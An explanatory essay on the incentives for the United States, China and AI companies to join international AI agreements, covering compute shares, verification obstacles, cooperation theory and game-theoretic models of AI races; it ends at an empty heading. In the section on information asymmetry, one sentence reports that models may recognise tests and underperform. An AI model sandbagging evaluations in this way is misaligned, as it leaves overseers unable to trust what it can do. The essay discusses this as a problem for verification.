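# Why powerful states and companies might join international AI agreements

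## Who could refuse to cooperate on AI, and what stands in the way

International AI agreements are commitments among states, and sometimes companies, about how they build, test or share artificial intelligence. Proposals range from a shared research laboratory to a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, which only a few governments and companies can build. A treaty without these few would mainly bind countries that have nothing to give up. But they can carry on perfectly well without a treaty, so they would need a reason to limit their work, admit inspectors to their data centres, or let others vote on what they do next.

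Whether a state or company cooperates depends a lot on what it can get without an agreement, which negotiation theorists call its outside option. The better that option is, the more an agreement must offer to persuade the state or company to join.

### Who can go ahead alone

Frontier models need computing power ("compute") from very large numbers of specialised chips. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the compute in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

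The compute shares are rougher than they look. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, gives the same split. But the data set behind it, Epoch's *GPU clusters*, covered only an estimated 10–20% of world cluster capacity in March 2025, and Epoch has since retired it. Epoch later used customs records instead, and its *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Counting by owner widens the gap. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. China's share is therefore somewhere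 between a twentieth and a seventh, and the American share is around three-quarters on most counts.

The two countries are much closer in the quality of their models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months in data through December 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model previewed in April 2026, about eight months behind. The writer Dan Wang estimated the American labs' lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency.

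Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, briefly seemed to upset these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated the change. The model ranked third in the world on one general index in July but ninth by mid-September, after new American releases, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). British and American government testers also had it attack a simulated corporate network in a 32-step test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. About seven months still looks like the best single estimate of the gap, though it clearly varies by skill.

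With a lead of seven months, the United States would expect to lose first place if it stopped AI development for a year on its own. A deal that also held China back would let it stop without expecting that loss. China would gain from anything that slowed the United States, but Chinese negotiators would surely notice that a ceiling on total computing power at present levels would lock in their country's disadvantage in chips.

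### The suppliers

Neither country makes its best chips on its own. ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. The United Nations panel listed all three steps among those in the supply chain where a single provider has 80% or more of the world market. In theory, this gives the Netherlands and Taiwan leverage over anyone who wants to build frontier AI, including the United States.

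In practice, the suppliers' leverage is mostly over China. Epoch's Daniel Carey modelled a shock to Taiwan's output and a decoupling of the US and Chinese economies, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to the summary in Epoch AI's collection. The suppliers' host governments have also moved towards Washington. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a non-binding American-led initiative on chip and mineral supply chains, in June 2026, and that Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. Suppliers can plausibly help to shut a country out of frontier AI, but it is much less clear that they could bring the United States into an agreement it did not want, since they would have to threaten their protector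 and one of their largest markets.

### Three obstacles

Suppose that both governments came to prefer a slower race. They would still face three difficulties, which any proposal has to deal with somehow.

**No enforcement authority.** No court or police force can compel a great power to keep its word. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs and one of them exceeded the limit, the other could protest, impose sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) analysed a treaty like this, assuming that no signatory can switch off another's chips. In that case, the great powers would have little material reason to comply, and cheating would mainly harm their reputation. Finke adds that reputation matters most if countries with and without advanced AI keep trading with each other,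 which is uncertain. Some researchers propose hardware that would let signatories hold keys to one another's data centres. Without such hardware, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to keep it, given what the others will do.

**Information asymmetry** means that one party knows things, such as its own progress or intentions, that others cannot observe. A company that has tested its new model for dangerous abilities knows the results, while government experts, according to the United Nations panel, mostly see the test data that the company chooses to share. The problem is worse between rival states. Verification, or checking on one another, might require access to the training process and to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is). Writers at Chatham House, the London policy institute, think that China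 cannot accept a third party having this access. They also think the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it likes. The UN panel warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and underperform, so even a developer that wants to report honestly may not know what its model can do.

**First-mover advantage** is the gain from reaching a capability before rivals do. For instance, a state whose models are the first to find a class of software flaws can repair its own systems and break into other people's before anyone else knows the flaws exist. The largest claimed gains would come from AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The Chatham House paper describes the hope of gaining a strategic advantage that rivals could not match, and the corresponding fear of losing the race.

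The size of this advantage may be the most important open question for the prospects of an agreement. If a rival catches up within seven months, being first brings a good year of sales and some intelligence coups, and a government might trade that away. If a lead grows by itself, the leader would be giving up far more. Frontier models increasingly help to produce the next generation of models, as the UN panel notes, which is some reason to expect leads to grow. But Chinese labs have stayed within 14 months of the frontier since 2023 with a fraction of the chips. That record covers only a few years, and AI did less of the research then. Governments will act on what they believe about the advantage, whether or not they are right.

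Each obstacle makes the others worse. A government might tolerate weak enforcement if it could see everything its rivals did, or tolerate poor visibility if coming second would do it little harm. When it can neither detect nor punish cheating, and thinks that coming second would be a disaster, it has a strong reason to defect, meaning to refuse, break or leave an agreement because acting alone benefits it more. If two governments both reason this way, they can both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, a pattern game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma.

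### Building together and holding back

The obstacles affect some agreements more than others. In a joint-production agreement, the parties build or buy something together. Examples include Intelsat for communications satellites, CERN for particle physics in Europe, and Gavi for vaccines in poorer countries. In a restraint agreement, the parties hold back from something they could do, such as building weapons or training larger models. Many AI proposals call for restraint, including proposals for pacing (slowing development so that safety work and institutions can keep up) and for a pause (stopping development for a time).

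The reasons to join are quite different. A country that helps to pay for a laboratory gets the use of a laboratory, and if it stops paying, the other members can shut it out. They will also notice at once that the money has not arrived. A country that limits its own AI development gets a safer world, but so does every country that refused to sign, and the most comfortable position is to stay outside while others hold back. Cheating may then take the form of an unmarked data centre that nobody else knows about. For this reason CERN's success says rather little about whether a government would give up a training run. (Gavi is an awkward case even among joint projects, since its donors pay for vaccines that mostly protect other countries' children.)

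Some proposals for AI also involve joint production. The United Nations panel says that developing AI now takes so much effort that coalitions of countries may have to pool data, capital, compute, energy and talent. Pooling clearly makes sense for the countries that share the last tenth of the world's large clusters. It makes much less sense for the United States, which would be pooling three-quarters of the compute with partners who have little. An American government would need some other reason to join, such as secure chip supplies, access to markets, or a say over what its allies build. Economists call such a benefit a side payment when it is offered to make joining worthwhile. Joint production can also be combined with restraint, for example in a shared project whose members promise not to run rival projects at home.

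Powerful states considering an agreement to restrain AI also want to know how they can leave it. Finke looked at the main arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies when the whole treaty should end because it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. For an AI treaty, Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and signatories should have time to stay ahead if an outsider starts building one. A state that can leave this easily gives up less by signing, but its partners also have less reason to rely on it.

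### Companies as parties

Only states sign treaties, but companies have most of the technology. According to the United Nations panel, the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI divisions of Google and Meta as the frontier developers with the most resources. Their Chinese competitors, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, generally have much less to spend. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined.

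These companies' interests may differ from their governments'. Competition rewards secrecy and speed, which gives them commercial reasons to resist inspections and limits on capability, as the Chatham House paper points out. They also have the money to lobby. The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. Sometimes their executives can speak to heads of government directly. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others discussed regulation with heads of government over a working lunch, according to Tanner and colleagues.

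Governments can nevertheless compel AI companies to cooperate. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that the leaders of Chinese labs cannot forget how Beijing turned on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020. American companies have less to fear, but a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. By the start of July, the administration had also imposed what Cameron Kerry, one of the briefing's authors, called an embargo on Anthropic's latest models.

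Companies depend on one another as well. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud providers, and five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world total, according to Epoch AI estimates. A government that wanted to enforce a limit at home could start with the owners of the data centres. So a company is in a weaker position to refuse a deal than its technology suggests, at least while its own government wants one. When the government does not want a deal, a company that would accept limits has to persuade its competitors directly, and it faces the same three obstacles.

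### What kinds of evidence exist

There is not yet a mature treaty among the leading AI powers to study, so most of the evidence is indirect. Game theory and mathematical models can show which conditions would make cooperation stable, but not whether those conditions hold. Statistical studies can measure what happened after states joined treaties, but states that join usually differ from those that stay out. Histories of particular agreements show what powerful members demanded and received, though they cover only a handful of cases, involving technologies very different from AI. Laboratory games and policy simulations allow controlled comparisons at much lower stakes, and surveys record what people say they would support. The record of AI diplomacy and company commitments is the most directly relevant evidence, but it covers only a few years.

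## Theories of cooperation when nobody can enforce the rules

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor separately questions two partners in crime. In the version in *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984), each serves 30 days on a minor charge if both stay silent, and a year if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Whatever the partner does, each prisoner serves less time by confessing, so both confess and serve a year instead of 30 days.

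Two states that could each hold back a weapon or a technology may be in a similar position. Suppose each gets 3 points a round (a round could be a year) if both hold back and 1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If they play only one round, each state gets more points by not holding back, whatever the other does, so neither holds back and both get 1.

### Retaliation over many rounds

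States usually deal with each other more than once, and a state that cheats today may suffer for it later. Two powers might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that the other could shoot back. Whether such a threat works depends on the weight, w, that a state puts on the next round compared with this one. This weight lies between 0 and 1, and it falls if leaders are impatient or think there may not be a next round. If a government values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain now, and sees a 20% chance that the contest will end by then, its w is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

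Suppose both states cooperate until one cheats, after which both defect forever. While both cooperate, each gets 3 per round. A state that cheats in the first round gets 5 in that round and 1 in each later round. If the first round counts for 1 − w of the total and all later rounds together count for w, cheating is worth 5(1 − w) + w on average, or 5 − 4w. Cooperation holds if this is no more than 3, so w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

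| Situation | Calculation | Lowest weight at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, cheating seen after one round | (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) | 0.5 |
| Cheating goes unseen for four rounds | fourth root of 0.5 | 0.84 |
| A strong state gets 2.5, not 1, when cooperation fails | (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) | 0.8 |
| The strong state also gets a side payment of 0.5 in each round in which it cooperates | (5 − 3.5)/(5 − 2.5) | 0.6 |

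The government with a weight of 0.72 would keep the basic deal. It would break the deal if it could cheat unseen for four rounds, because it would collect 5 points in each of them before anyone punished it. It would also break it if it were the strong state and nobody paid it to stay.

If the weaker state funds the side payment, it gets only 2.5 from cooperating, and the weight it needs rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. That already makes it more tempted to leave than the state it is paying, so a bigger payment would make the deal less stable.

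The numbers are arbitrary, but more generally, an agreement is easier to enforce when states care more about the future, notice violations sooner, gain less from cheating and lose more from having no agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) derives these effects from a model in which time runs continuously. The form of retaliation matters too. Under tit-for-tat, where each state copies the other's last move, the basic deal needs a weight of 0.67 on the future, because a state that cheats can return to cooperation after only one bad round.

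All this holds only if the victim can still retaliate. If one round of successful cheating brought 5 points in every later round too, no weight on future rounds would be high enough to sustain cooperation, because cheating would always bring more than the 3 points from cooperating. Fearon raises this problem for civil wars, in which a faction that seizes the state can destroy its opponents or weaken them for good. A technology that gave its first owner a decisive and lasting advantage would have the same effect, because the threat to resume racing would not deter a state that had already won.

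A less extreme version arises when each round shifts the balance of power a little. A state may then refuse a profitable deal because it fears what its partner will do with the proceeds. Fearon points out that this fear can block cooperation only if the two states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance, and that writers who stress the fear have not explained why they couldn't. One can imagine such a division with trade or money, but it is harder to see how two governments would arrange equal progress in a technology when neither can measure the other's.

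### Which deal?

Governments have to choose among many possible treaties, and they disagree about which is best. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out this problem because it has only one way to cooperate. The political scientist Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that this disagreement was the main difficulty with rules for radio, telephones and satellites. Governments disagreed over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that can't be improved for one party without hurting another.

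In a simple game, two countries both want a common technical standard, but each prefers the one its own firms already use. The country whose standard wins gets 3, the other gets 2, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Once they agree, neither has any reason to cheat, because going back alone would bring it 0. The conflict is over which standard to choose, and the country that can more easily wait will probably win. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used games like this to argue that power matters more to the emergence of social rules than most economists think.

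Krasner's cases suggest that a powerful state joins international rules when it cannot get what it needs alone. Governments agreed on rules for dividing up the radio spectrum, where no state could settle the matter alone, since even a superpower's radio is useless if its neighbours transmit on the same frequency. Those rules later changed as national power changed. No international rules emerged for broadcasting across borders or observing the earth from space, where power was lopsided and governments did not agree on basic principles.

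Fearon objects to treating problems as either a fight over terms or a temptation to cheat. Nearly every agreement involves both, first haggling and then enforcement, and the two interact. In his model, two states must choose between two deals, one better for each of them. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and both bear the cost of having no agreement in the meantime. In the equilibria where they do not settle at once, the average delay is

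(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the difference between the better and the worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which leaders discount the future. In Fearon's example the difference is 1, each state loses 5 a year and the discount rate is 10%. The average delay is then one year, and the chance of a settlement within that year is 63%. If the leaders discounted by only 2%, the formula would give an average of five years.

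When states expect to need a treaty for a long time, it is easier to enforce, because they have more cooperation to lose. But they also have more reason to fight over its terms, because they will have to live with them for longer. States that expect to need an agreement only briefly should settle quickly, but will have less reason to keep their word. If each state is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, holding out is also evidence that a state can manage without one.

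Fearon reads the early nuclear arms race as a contest of this kind. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". On Fearon's reading, Washington wanted to end the race but thought it would get better terms by waiting. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded from the same period that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could have got. The two readings are difficult to tell apart from the outside, because a government may reject a deal whether it is holding out for better terms or does not want one at all.

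The model's logic is stronger than the evidence for it. Fearon calls his assessment preliminary, and leaders' discount rates are very hard to measure. The model also allows only two possible deals, while real negotiators can settle on something in between. When many compromises are possible, some models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays.

His account also explains why serious negotiations seldom seem to fail because governments fear cheating. Governments that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to bargain over its terms, so they may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The talks historians can study are therefore mostly ones where enforcement already looked feasible. (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had made a related point about the treaties that states choose to sign.) By this logic, a run of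 vague declarations may mean that governments see no way to enforce anything stronger, even if they would like to.

When several states negotiate, a state that holds out risks the others going ahead without it. During the talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany signaled that they could set up a free trade area between themselves if Britain kept stalling. Fearon notes that such threats work on states whose participation is not essential to an agreement. A limit on frontier AI could hardly work unless both the United States and China joined, so neither needs to worry much about being left out.

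### Small treaties and shallow ones

With many countries, the problem becomes one of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. The economist Scott Barrett has studied environmental treaties that address this problem since the 1990s. These treaties have to be self-enforcing, because nobody can force a state to sign and a state can usually withdraw after giving notice.

This keeps treaties small when the obligations are heavy. Suppose there are ten countries, that cutting pollution costs a country 5, and that each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 2. If all ten cut, each gains 20 − 5 = 15. If only four sign and cut, each of them gains 8 − 5 = 3. But if one of the four leaves, the other three still gain 6 − 5 = 1 each, so they keep cutting, and the one that left gains 6 without cutting. A treaty of three is stable, because if one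 of them left, the remaining two would each get a benefit of 4 at a cost of 5 and would stop cutting. The seven countries outside that treaty each gain 6.

If the benefit of each cut rises from 2 to 4, the gain from full cooperation more than doubles, to 35 each, but the stable treaty shrinks to two members, because two are now enough to make cutting worthwhile. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used richer models and found that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often harder to achieve when there is most to gain from it.

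Threatening to retaliate forever, as in the two-state game, may not deter members from cheating, because everyone would be better off forgiving a cheat and starting again. Governments do renegotiate, so the cheat can expect this. Two states can solve the problem by making the cheat cooperate for a while as the victim defects, so that the victim benefits from the punishment. With three or more states, punishing one member usually hurts some of the others. Barrett concludes that full cooperation may then be out of reach, even for patient governments.

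The alternative is a treaty that almost everybody signs because it requires very little. Members have little reason to leave, so mild punishments are enough. Barrett thinks this "broad but shallow" kind is better for some problems, including climate change, where the total cost of cutting emissions falls as more countries take part. But full membership and good compliance are then almost no evidence that the treaty has changed anyone's behaviour.

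A broad and deep treaty needs a punishment that its members would actually carry out. Trade restrictions are the usual candidate, but they also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett argues that they were credible for ozone-depleting chemicals mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. For climate change, Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that powerful trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy, and proposed separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

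Barrett finds that side payments by themselves have almost no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain, because someone then has to make sure that the payers pay. This is a more pessimistic result than in the worked example above, largely because the payments serve different purposes. In the example, the payment compensates one state for an unusually good outside option, whereas among similar countries payments mostly shift the temptation to defect from one country to another.

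Frontier AI has few producers, so a treaty among two or three of them could require major commitments and still cover most of the activity. This should make cooperation easier on AI than on the climate. Problems would arise later if countries outside the treaty began to catch up and the members could not get them to join.

### Joining because the others have gone ahead

Some agreements, unlike those in Barrett's model, leave countries that stay out worse off than before. In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber argued that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they can set up an institution without the others and benefit from it, which changes the others' options. Suppose a country has a payoff of 10 under present arrangements. Two of its neighbours then form a bloc that diverts trade, leaving the country with 6 if it stays out and 8 if it joins. It joins voluntarily, but is worse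 off than if the bloc had never formed. Gruber applied the argument to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the North American trade agreement.

Keohane had made a related point about the years after 1945, when the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its hold on Middle Eastern oil. Both gave Britain more to lose by resisting American plans for trade and money. Some of the British who accepted those plans saw them as expensive but necessary.

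If this account is right, the founders write the rules, and weaker states join later and complain. But the fact that a state signed doesn't show whether it gains from the institution or has merely lost its alternative. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the state would prefer that the institution had never existed, and governments have reasons to misstate that preference in both directions. In a review, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credited Gruber with new insights into why states join but disagreed with his explanation of why institutions have grown in number and strength.

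Go-it-alone power has little effect on a state with a good alternative. An American-led group that shared chips and models might draw in a middling power that would be badly hurt by being left out. The group would put pressure on China only to the extent that it could make China worse off, and China might respond by building a rival group.

### Why a leader might bind itself

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry asked why strong states ever accept rules that restrict them if they get their way so easily. He looked for an answer in the settlements that followed great wars, chiefly those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A victor has more power just after the war than it will have later. It can dominate the other states, withdraw, or offer them a bargain in which it accepts limits on its own conduct and they accept an order that suits it. If the order's institutions last, the leader still benefits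 when its advantage has faded. The weaker states get some protection against being bullied or abandoned. Ikenberry thought that democracies could make this offer more believably, because foreigners can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them.

The bargain depends on institutions surviving a change in the balance of power. Keohane argues that cooperation can continue after the dominant state that helped found them has declined, because institutions are easier to maintain than to create. The more recent record is mixed. A Carnegie Endowment paper on global governance describes shocks to the old order as major powers quarrelled and defected, but also finds that it has remained resilient.

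Ikenberry's argument gives a leading state a reason to bind itself only if it expects to decline. If it expects its lead to grow, it has no reason to accept limits now and can ask for better terms later. A rising state also has a reason to wait, because it too will be stronger later. A rapid shift in power can also undo an existing deal. In the worked example, a state that places a weight of 0.7 on future payoffs and gets 1 when cooperation fails keeps the agreement, because it needs a weight of only 0.5. If its payoff when cooperation fails then rises to 2.5, it needs a weight of 0.8 and leaves, though neither its patience nor the treaty has changed.

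Keohane's own explanation depends less on decline. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that neighbours can often solve a problem by bargaining, without a regulator. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the factory has every right to pollute, both gain if the laundry pays it an amount between those sums to stop. But this requires clear legal rights, full information and negotiations that cost nothing, and world politics has none of these.

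Institutions partly make up for the lack of enforcement by giving governments information about one another, a regular place to meet, and basic principles they don't have to renegotiate every time a question comes up. They also put several issues before the same officials, who can then trade a concession on one for help with another. When a different ministry handles each issue, the ministry that would have to make the concession tends to object. A powerful state may accept some constraint in exchange for these benefits because it makes more deals than anyone else.

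Rules that others accept as legitimate can also partly replace threats, which saves a leading state money and effort. Under the world trade rules of the time, Keohane explains, a government that gave one partner forbidden favours had committed a violation with implications for many other issues, and the rules justified retaliation. The leading state has to obey the rules fairly often itself if it wants others to keep accepting them.

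Keohane built this theory for the rich market economies, which traded heavily and expected to continue. Many were also allies. He notes that some institutions exist to put outsiders at a disadvantage, and does not claim that institutions always improve the world. Under his theory, governments would cooperate most where they already have many dealings with one another and want more. An institution that supplies information is less useful to a government whose main advantage is a secret.

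### Bargaining at home

The theories so far treat each state as a single player with a single set of payoffs. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) instead describes negotiation as a game at two levels. A government bargains with foreign governments at one level and with its own legislature, ministries, industries and voters at the other. Putnam called the deals that would win approval at home a government's "win-set". An international agreement is possible only if the win-sets of all the parties overlap.

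Suppose agreements are rated for strictness from 0 to 100. If one country's legislature will approve anything up to 60 and its partner insists on at least 40, the two can agree on anything from 40 to 60. If an industry persuades the legislature to go no higher than 35, no deal is possible, although the two heads of government may want one as much as before. A narrow win-set (the range of agreements a legislature will approve) can also help in bargaining. A negotiator who can truthfully say that the legislature will never accept more than 45 may get 45, but if both sides try this, they may reach no agreement.

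Industries do well in domestic bargaining over an international deal when its costs fall on a few firms and its benefits are spread across everyone else. The firms have a lot at stake and can easily organise, while each member of the public has too little at stake to bother. Keohane notes that governments often protect politically influential industries from foreign competition, even where freer trade would benefit the country as a whole. A limit on AI training runs would fit this pattern, with a handful of companies bearing most of the direct cost.

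Industries can also push for agreements. Exporters want foreign markets opened, and a firm that already faces strict rules at home would like its foreign rivals to face them too. Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Some officials in each government already wanted the policy, and the foreign demand helped them win the argument at home. In work that Fearon cites, Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign that fear of cheating had hampered those talks.

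Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from what he called involuntary defection, in which a government signs in good faith and then cannot get the deal approved or carried out. The United States Constitution makes this a real risk, since a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators present. Better verification would not reduce that risk, so foreign partners have to judge American domestic politics, and they may reasonably ask for more in return if the Senate might reject the treaty.

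The two-level game is better at predicting which governments will find it hard to join an agreement than what they will agree to, partly because a government's win-set, the range of deals it could get approved at home, is much easier to identify after a vote than before one. The theory also matters less when a leader can act alone or when an emergency silences the usual lobbies. Domestic limits sometimes help governments reach a deal. The Kennedy Round of trade talks lasted until May 1967, when the American president's negotiating authority from Congress was about to expire. His administration had not asked for an extension, so the other governments could see that waiting would bring no further concessions, and they settled shortly before the deadline.

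## Mathematical models of AI races and agreements

General theories of cooperation do not specify how much the winner of an AI race would gain or how much harm the race could do. Researchers have built mathematical models that treat both as variables and work out what competitors would do at different values.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Later modellers still start from it. Each team decides how careful to be, and care slows it down, so each is tempted to skimp on safety. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them makes a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

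*Racing to the precipice* finds that, surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other. A team that knows its rival is slightly ahead knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front, and the rival can work this out too. A team that doesn't know its rival's capabilities cannot tell whether the same cut would make a difference. Information can also reduce the danger, since a team that overestimates its rival may take unnecessary risks. A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, therefore compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. These effects matter for agreements because verification gives rivals information about each other.

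### When a pause could pay

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would stop racing out of self-interest. The prize is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each state either races or pauses, and four variables determine its choice:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
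- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built the system. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty makes a lead of a given size less decisive.

In the model, a state that races moves faster than one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, a risk it would not face if it won while pausing. The 15% is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with over 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. The 15% is not calculated from these answers, and the respondents were judging AI in general, which may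 or may not involve an uncoordinated race.

The model has four possible outcomes. The table gives the values of C that produce each one, using the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty.

| Outcome | Two equal rivals | A frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races ("Subversion") | does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
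| Either both pause or both race, depending on trust ("Trust") | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

In Subversion, the leader will probably win even if it is careful, so racing would mostly add danger. The laggard's best hope is to cut corners while the leader is careful, and it considers the risk worth taking. Pausing alone may therefore make sense for the leader without ending the race. To end it, the leader would also have to change the laggard's incentives.

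A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once C exceeds 0.8, rather than 1.6. Greater uncertainty also helps, because cutting corners then gains them less. If uncertainty doubles, equal rivals pause without needing trust once C exceeds 2.2, rather than 8.9.

The model's "moratorium" is milder than a real ban, however, because one of the states always builds superintelligence, even when both pause. The pause only removes the risk, and the leader is still more likely to be the one that builds superintelligence. A real ban would require the leader to give it up, at least for a time, so the model probably understates how much a leader would have to fear a race before agreeing to a ban.

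Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Their affiliation matters less for the algebra, which anyone can check, than for the paper's final claim that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people commonly assume. The paper supports that claim with open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. These show growing concern, but none of them measures the C that a government would use in its decisions.

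### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises used to justify an American race for superintelligence are reasons to avoid one. These premises are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would also threaten the state that built it, and anyone who did control it could overpower everyone else in the country. The United States and its rival should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each should race only if it expects the other to.

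In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table seems to swap these last two values, but the argument needs them in this order.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better if q is above 1/9. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to be above 1/2.

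They also describe a case in which a state would race regardless. The United States is about to finish a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. The argument works well against someone who believes in a decisive advantage, but less well against someone who expects a large commercial lead and little danger.

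*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The kind of problem the countries face depends on the numerical values used in the model. Each country develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates, and if either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

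Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating then gains it 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, but both countries lose c if either accelerates. If c is below 1.6, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 1.6, mutual restraint is stable. But a mutual race is stable too, because a country whose rival is accelerating loses c either way and does better by accelerating too.

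In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them, and the countries also benefit from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose c is 0.6, so accelerating would be the better choice in a single round, and the normal pace yields 0.5 more per round than accelerating alone. The normal pace is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below a third. Governments may therefore find it easier to cooperate when they think AGI is decades away than when they expect it next year, though they have more urgent reasons to try in the second case.

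### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

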